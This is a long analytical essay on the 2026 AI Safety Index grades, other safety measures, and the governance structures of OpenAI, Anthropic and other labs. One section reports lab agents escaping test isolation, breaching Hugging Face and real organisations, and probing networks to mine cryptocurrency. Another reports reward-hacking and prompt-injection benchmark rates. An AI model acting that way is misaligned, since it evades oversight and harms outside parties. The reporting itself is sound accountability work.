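| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
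| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The published score is higher because the institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters, and the conversion drops anything above a letter's threshold. Suppose three reviewers give a company B, B- and C+ in one domain. The mean is 2.67, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, so the company's letter is C+, worth 2.3, but the full 2.67 counts towards its overall score. All nine published scores are higher than the average of the company's letters, as one would expect if the institute rounds letters down.

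The rounding matters most for OpenAI, whose score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. The institute gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the text. A C would be a drop from the C+ OpenAI got in the winter, but a drop that small is poor evidence that the company got worse, especially since the institute had meanwhile added two indicators and a new panel member, Robert Trager of Oxford. The institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, which is true but imprecise, since the best grade in the table is a D+.

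### What the reviewers found

The three leaders are close together in risk assessment. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, hire outsiders to test them too, and pay people who report flaws. Reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, and one credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself or scheme against its developers. But no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do serious harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that its staff had used a model widely before outside testing was complete.

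Five of the nine companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, but they criticised Anthropic and the other leading labs for weakening their pause commitments. They found that the frameworks seldom set numerical thresholds and often leave it unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

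Russell told the Future of Life Institute that companies had once promised to release systems only with suitable safety measures, but were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The weakened frameworks allow that, but OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to his claim.

The lowest grades are for existential safety, which covers a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. According to the reviewers, even the three leaders have no explicit strategy for controlling such systems, and score above the rest mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer objected to the labs' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention." The labs could answer that a developer who detects a problem can hold the model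 back, and Amodei's case for careful builders depends on this. How well this works depends on the rules that make a lab act on what it detects, which the reviewers found weak.

Another reviewer questioned alignment as the main strategy, because a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user or helps a hacker is arguably following the user's wishes too closely. This is a fair criticism of a model trained only to please its user. It applies less to alignment in the wider sense the labs usually intend, where the model also considers its developer's rules and other people's interests.

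Governance grades reflect a company's legal structure and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and mentioned retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind and an allegedly retaliatory firing at OpenAI.

On information sharing, Anthropic is the only company that publishes both the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI lost credit for opposing California's SB 53, and Google DeepMind lost credit because reviewers saw a gap between the public warnings of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's uncooperative stance on policy.

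### How far to trust the grades

The institute relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, so a company may get a poor grade because it discloses little rather than because it is careless. The institute could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

Mistral did not, and told AFP that the institute's framework does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The complaint has some merit, since one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, which is hard once they have the parameters. But it doesn't explain Mistral's other results, such as its model's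 score of 0.67 on HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests scored from 0 to 1. That was the lowest score of the eight models tested.

A company's grade may reveal little about its model. In the same tests, Alibaba's model had the highest HELM Safety score, at 0.98, yet the company got a D- overall because it publishes no safety framework and little about its risk assessment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The data also contain at least one mistake. The average of 0.87 for Google's model leaves out a zero on a test of social discrimination. With the zero it would be 0.70, though a score of exactly zero looks more like a failed test run than a real result.

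The grades also depend on the reviewers' discretion. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of sharply different views. Some reviewers are also campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns for AI regulation, and it says it wants the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. Its press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), appears on its website beside news of its multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for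 a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute therefore has a motive to want low grades in general, but less of a motive to put Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind or Meta ahead of xAI, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the absolute grades.

### What the labs can show in their favour

The leading labs publish a system card for each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. They also publish a good deal of safety research. Reviewers singled out Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen users' prompts and the model's answers, and Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models for signs of misalignment. On the HELM Safety benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.96.

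The labs have also made problems public and acted on them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. It banned the accounts, notified those affected and published an account of the campaign. Critics wanted more technical detail so that they could check Anthropic's account. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. When an update made one of its models excessively flattering, OpenAI withdrew the update worldwide.

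Since the index closed, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in the outside evaluators they promised, although Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's evaluators only "somewhat embedded". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay in which Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

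All this is more than the companies in the lower half of the table can show. But it is limited as evidence because the labs mostly decide what to test, whom to invite and what to publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish what they find.

### Measures made by others

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, has rated the safety frameworks separately. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its method, which applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks. The criteria come from established practice in other high-risk industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, no company rated higher than "weak". Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI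 18%.

The top two places match the index, but this agreement is less independent than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks domain and had its own reviewers do only the grading. The two rankings differ on Google DeepMind, which SaferAI placed below Meta because DeepMind makes few firm commitments.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, has no such connection. It scores how much companies disclose about their main models, including the training data, the computing power and what happens after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in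 the middle. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly included companies, so the same firms did not necessarily become 18 points more secretive. Still, a company can rank high among the frontier labs and be only moderately open.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including all the leading American labs. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed signatories that had not, such as the Chinese company 01.AI. This record is mixed, and it measures only publication. It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks when doing so is expensive, and the main evidence on that is the weakened pause commitments.

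The newest measure, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, tests how the models themselves behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched it in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without really doing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

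Google did best on another benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to read. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, against 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. A lab can therefore be among the best on one hazard and the worst on another, which a single overall grade conceals. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since it develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's poor result suggests that Gray Swan did not favor its partner.

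### Unauthorised actions by the labs' agents

Reward hacking can also affect systems outside the laboratory. The attack that led OpenAI to pause training targeted Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability.

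OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published their own findings on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a figure AFP also reported. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported.

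Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

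In an earlier case, Alibaba's experimental agent ROME began probing internal networks during routine training without being told to. It also opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed it. The company described the episode in a research paper, and a reviewer for the index thought the company had handled the problem properly.

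The incidents show that the two labs with the highest grades could not reliably keep their agents inside a test. Nobody has shown that any of these agents wanted to harm anyone, and in the Hugging Face case the apparent motive was almost trivial. The incidents also expose a limit of the index, because the reviewers graded Anthropic without knowing about its breaches. These dated back to April, before the 3 June cutoff for evidence, but the public did not hear of them until the end of July. Anthropic may not have known about them when it was graded either.

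Uneven disclosure makes the companies even harder to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated these incidents and disclosed them, so they have more known failures than a company that does not look for them. A short list of known failures at xAI or DeepSeek is therefore not evidence of better control.

### Deaths and other harms to users

Most of the evidence that AI products have contributed to deaths comes from lawsuits, several of which the index cites. Their claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

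Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the company deliberately removed long-standing protections in the weeks and months before he died, and cite its own policy documents. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son it was safe to combine two drugs, and that the combination killed him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has since replaced the version he used.

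Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that Google was a "co-creator" of the product because it had supplied money, staff and technology. Google says Character.AI is a separate company that designed its own models. Her case and four similar ones settled in 2026, so no court ruled on who was right.

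Joel Gavalas alleges in a lawsuit that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his 36-year-old son into a supposed romance and drove him to suicide, the Guardian reported in March 2026. Google answered that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the son to a crisis hotline many times. If that is right, the case raises the hard question of whether a warning is enough when the conversation otherwise continues as before.

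Other cases involve harm to third parties. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to BBC reports cited in the index, twelve OpenAI employees had seen signs of an imminent threat in the attacker's conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI instead banned the account eight months before the attack, and the attacker opened another. The company first said that the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised, and OpenAI made its criteria for alerting the police more flexible.

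This is stronger evidence about a lab's conduct than most of the suits, because it concerns a decision that people at the company made after seeing the warning. OpenAI came close to conceding that its old criteria were wrong when it changed them. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in a university shooting. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources.

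Researchers found that xAI's Grok model had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including some 23,000 that depicted children, the Guardian reported. xAI at first blamed users, then restricted the Grok account on the social network X. But the Guardian found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms.

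Meta's low grade in this domain is harder to interpret. One reviewer cited a New Mexico jury's $375 million penalty over child safety, but that verdict was about Meta's platforms in general, and Meta had asked the judge to keep AI chatbots out of the trial.

None of these cases shows how common such harm is. Chatbots have an enormous number of users, some of whom would have come to harm anyway and some of whom a chatbot may have helped. The index doesn't establish how common it is either, and the institute admits that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the total. Cumming reports a more modest recommendation from the winter reviewers, which a company could follow without better statistics. They said OpenAI should do more to prevent suicide and "act less adversarially toward alleged victims."

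### The return to military work

The institute added military use to the index in 2026 because an error in a weapons system can kill people and because defence contracts give a company reasons to relax its own rules.

OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. By the end of that year it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. After a public backlash, it added contract language against intentional surveillance of Americans. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted a partnership with NATO.

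Google accepted a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology when it bought the company in 2014. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, it publicly pledged not to build weapons. It deleted that pledge in February 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, despite objections from about 600 staff. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies and contractors in November 2024, as an exception to its rule against military use.

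The companies argue that democracies should lead in military AI because their adversaries are developing it too. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, adds that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to decide how to use a technology. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but it doesn't explain why the companies made the earlier promises. Critics say such promises seem to last only until keeping them puts the companies at a disadvantage.

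Anthropic is partly an exception. The institute lists it among the companies that dropped a ban, but gives no date for any Anthropic ban and says the company entered national-security work early, starting with a partnership with the data company Palantir in November 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its models, insisting that they not be used for mass surveillance at home or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company, and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. Anthropic sued. The company kept to its stated limits despite serious consequences, which is evidence against the view that no such commitment survives pressure.

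The limits still permit a great deal. According to the index, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February and killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Washington Post reporting suggested that Claude may have had a role in selecting the target, as part of a targeting system built with Palantir. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military's investigation was still open when the institute gathered its evidence.

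Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system in the strike, according to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. He is right about the wording, since a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a system that helps people choose targets, even if they choose wrongly. But a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot know whether the person in charge did more than approve a list of targets.

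## Whether company structures can hold a lab to its mission

Anthropic's managers lost the company business when they refused the Pentagon's terms. Other managers might choose differently, and so might the same ones under more pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to guard against this by writing their missions into their legal structures and giving some power over the board to people who do not represent investors. Critics doubt that such powers are very effective once investors have put in tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

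### Four ways to bind a company

A controlling nonprofit is the strictest arrangement on paper. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors usually choose their own successors. If it controls a company, it appoints and removes that company's directors. A state attorney general can sue if the nonprofit's directors misuse its assets. Investors have no say in choosing the directors, so they cannot legally vote out those who put the mission first. In practice, the directors still depend on staff, who can leave, and on investors, who can withhold funding.

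A capped-profit company limits what investors can take out but doesn't change who appoints or removes the board. When OpenAI adopted this form in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The cap is meant to weaken the motive for putting profit first. Investors can sue to enforce their contracts, but the public cannot sue to enforce the cap, and the board and the investors can agree to change it. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for its caps to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years.

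A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Shareholders elect and remove the directors unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, a court will accept the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Since 2020, the board has needed the approval of only a simple majority of the voting stock to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation, unless the charter requires more. The form therefore lets directors put the mission first but seldom forces them to.

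A trust can also hold a special share that elects some or all of the directors but has no claim on profits. The trustees appoint and can remove those directors, and they often choose their own successors. Anthropic uses this arrangement. The trust agreement determines who can sue to enforce it. Anthropic has not published its agreement, but lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in 2023 that the company and some long-standing groups of shareholders could enforce it. A trust's weak point is the procedure for changing its special share, because whoever can change it can outvote the trustees.

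### OpenAI's path from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Under its founding certificate, it was not organised for the private gain of any person. Donations were far too small for scaling, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, which it said the nonprofit would govern. Microsoft became a partner the same year. The company warned investors that it might never make a profit and that its duty to the mission came before any duty to them.

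The nonprofit's board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No investor had a vote. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of some $86 billion. Altman was back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

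The episode shows that a board with full legal power can lose to people who have no votes, if the company is worthless without them. It does not clearly show that financial interests override a lab's mission, as critics often claim. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, and according to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also barely explained themselves to the staff, who might have reacted differently to a clear account.

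In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work. OpenAI argued that building AGI would take far more capital than it had expected, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional shares. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had made part of its promised funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025.

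In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others opposed OpenAI's planned restructuring in *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They argued that the nonprofit could not properly sell its control of the company at any price. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. In the signatories' view, controlling a company that may build AGI serves that purpose directly, and no amount of money would buy the same influence over AGI later. They also objected that the restructuring would replace a duty the attorneys general could enforce with a duty to balance the mission against other interests, which only shareholders could enforce.

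On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It still dropped the caps on profit. In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of material about the restructuring, Altman's integrity, the company's safety practices and its leaders' conflicts of interest. The collection is plainly the work of opponents, but much of it consists of OpenAI's own documents and statements by former insiders.

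The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the Foundation gained from this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors to a total of $1 trillion, an invented figure. The nonprofit would have received only the value above that amount, whereas its 26% stake now gives it a share of any value. Ignoring the warrant, both arrangements would give it about $350 billion if the company were worth about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the old terms would have given it $4 trillion and the new ones would give it $1.3 trillion. In effect,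 the nonprofit gets more if OpenAI is modestly successful, but has given up most of the gain from the extreme success that the caps were designed for.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California each agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation, on conditions that go well beyond ordinary company law:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
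- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board but not join it.
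- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The rule on safety is much stronger than the balancing duty of a normal public benefit corporation, because it doesn't let directors weigh profit at all. But it applies only to safety and security, so directors may still weigh the mission against shareholders' returns in decisions about jobs, prices or who gets access to AGI.

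The bigger weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Someone who has just approved a product launch as a company director is poorly placed to overrule it as a Foundation director. The one-year condition requires only two Foundation directors to be off the company's board, so most of the overlap can remain.

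There is also little sign that the Foundation's committee has used its power to halt a release. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, but according to public accounts, the company's managers made those decisions. The committee may have pressed them in private. If the Foundation published a case in which the committee and the managers disagreed, that would be good evidence for the structure.

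### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had "stolen a charity" and enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring.

OpenAI answered that its mission had not changed and that a nonprofit board still ran it. It also argued that Musk had given the money without requiring OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, that he had pushed for a for-profit arm, and that he sued only after founding a competitor. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm and estimated that it had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.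 That fits a stake of about a quarter in a company then valued at $852 billion.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal explains in *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury decided that he had known by 2021 of the conduct he was suing over. He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court.

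Musk is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. That question is still open, but few people can raise it in court. Musk was a rich donor with excellent lawyers and personal knowledge of the company, and he sued too late. Members of the public, for whose benefit OpenAI exists, mostly have no right to sue. That leaves the attorneys general, who have already accepted the new structure.

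### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation and has never had a controlling nonprofit. Its stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" who are experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

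The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They elect four of the company's seven directors through a single Class T share. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they would have to act through the directors they choose.

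The trust nominates the director for the fourth of those seats, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent before anyone can take or lose the seat, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust can therefore fill three seats freely, the founders can fill another three through their own share, and the deciding seat goes to somebody both sides accept. It is accurate to say that the trust elects a majority of the board, but this makes it sound more powerful than it is. If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei over the founders' objections, they would need the vote of a director whom the founders' committee had approved.

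*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the charter in force shortly before the listing let the chief executive break a tied board vote. One of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, so a three-to-three split would have left the decision to Amodei.

It is harder to establish how shareholders can change the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which it called a failsafe because the arrangement was an experiment. The pre-listing charter contained no such override. Under that charter, the company needed the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. From this, loops inferred that the failsafe was in the unpublished trust agreement.

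Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new charter as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through Class E stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This is a clever way to give more votes to people who won't keep the money, but it doesn't make them neutral. Staff who have devoted their careers to building frontier AI may want to continue even if they give every share away. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

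Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to Head Topics, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also said the trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point. Competent general governance is worth having, but it may not be enough when the directors have to judge whether a model is safe to train.

### What the stock-market listing changed

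Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on 18 November by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Outside shareholders in a listed company can normally discipline managers who ignore profit, but Anthropic's have almost no way to do so because its seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. If the company issues more stock, the share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

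According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, four of the seven founders can normally decide how the share votes. If there is no majority among them, the vote generally follows the split among ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without payment. The trust would keep its four seats and the public would elect the other three.

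The biggest corporate investors have no general voting rights either. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N stock. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of that stock alongside the public offering.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with the New York Times, where the Ochs-Sulzberger family has controlled the board through special stock since the 1960s. The comparison with Zuckerberg and Musk is less flattering, because founder control protects whatever the founders want. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety after resisting shareholders who had tried for years to raise the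 matter. In that case, outside investors favored caution and the founder could ignore them.

Because its founders control it, Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or an independent nominating committee. This exemption permits the founder-led committee that can veto the trust's candidate for the deciding seat.

In one respect, the listing makes the mission easier to enforce. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a shareholder of an unlisted Anthropic would have needed some $30 billion of stock to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. Now $2 million is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November. Pension funds, foundations and a fair number of individuals could hold that much. But an investor could also sue on the ground that Anthropic had sacrificed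 too much profit, and in either case the courts would be reluctant to second-guess directors.

Anthropic has prepared for that complaint by warning buyers in the prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Investors didn't seem to mind in November, when the shares opened 34% above the offer price. They may accept the mission, or they may not expect it to cost them much.

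Financial pressure can influence a company even without shareholder votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has made commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. A long pause would leave the company paying for a huge amount of idle hardware. For the moment, the listing has made a pause easier to afford, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which is more than the first year's commitments. The pressure will return once that money is spent, because the remaining commitments will still be due.

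On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz finds a more limited commitment in the registration statement, where Anthropic describes slowing down as something the industry must do together. Anthropic can be sued if the filing misleads investors, so the filing is probably the better guide to what the company will do if its rivals don't slow down.

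### Labs with no separate guardian

Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years after Google bought the company negotiating for more autonomy, possibly through a nonprofit-like structure, before Google ended the talks. DeepMind is now a division of Google, which Alphabet owns. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

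Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC found that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since absorbed xAI, and SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
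| Structure | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Division of Google, owned by Alphabet | Part of SpaceX |
| Who appoints the board | The Foundation | The trust fills four seats, one with a board committee's consent; founders' votes decide three | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk |
| Who can remove directors | The Foundation | The trust for its own seats, one with the committee's consent; founders' votes decide the rest | Alphabet's shareholders | SpaceX's shareholders |
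| Who can sue over the mission | Attorneys general, through the Foundation; holders of 2% of the stock | Holders of $2 million in stock | Nobody; shareholders can sue over ordinary duties | Nobody; shareholders can sue over ordinary duties |
| What can outvote the mission | No shareholder vote, but staff and investors can walk away | Founders and employees together | Page and Brin | Musk |

Such a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to behave well. But at Google DeepMind and xAI, a safety-minded manager who loses an argument with the controlling shareholders has no independent body to appeal to.

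### Whether promises survive capital pressure

Some critics conclude from this history that no founder's promise survives enough financial pressure. That claim is impossible to refute, because whenever a promise holds, these critics can say that the pressure was not yet great enough. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, made the weaker and reasonable claim in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the profit motive.

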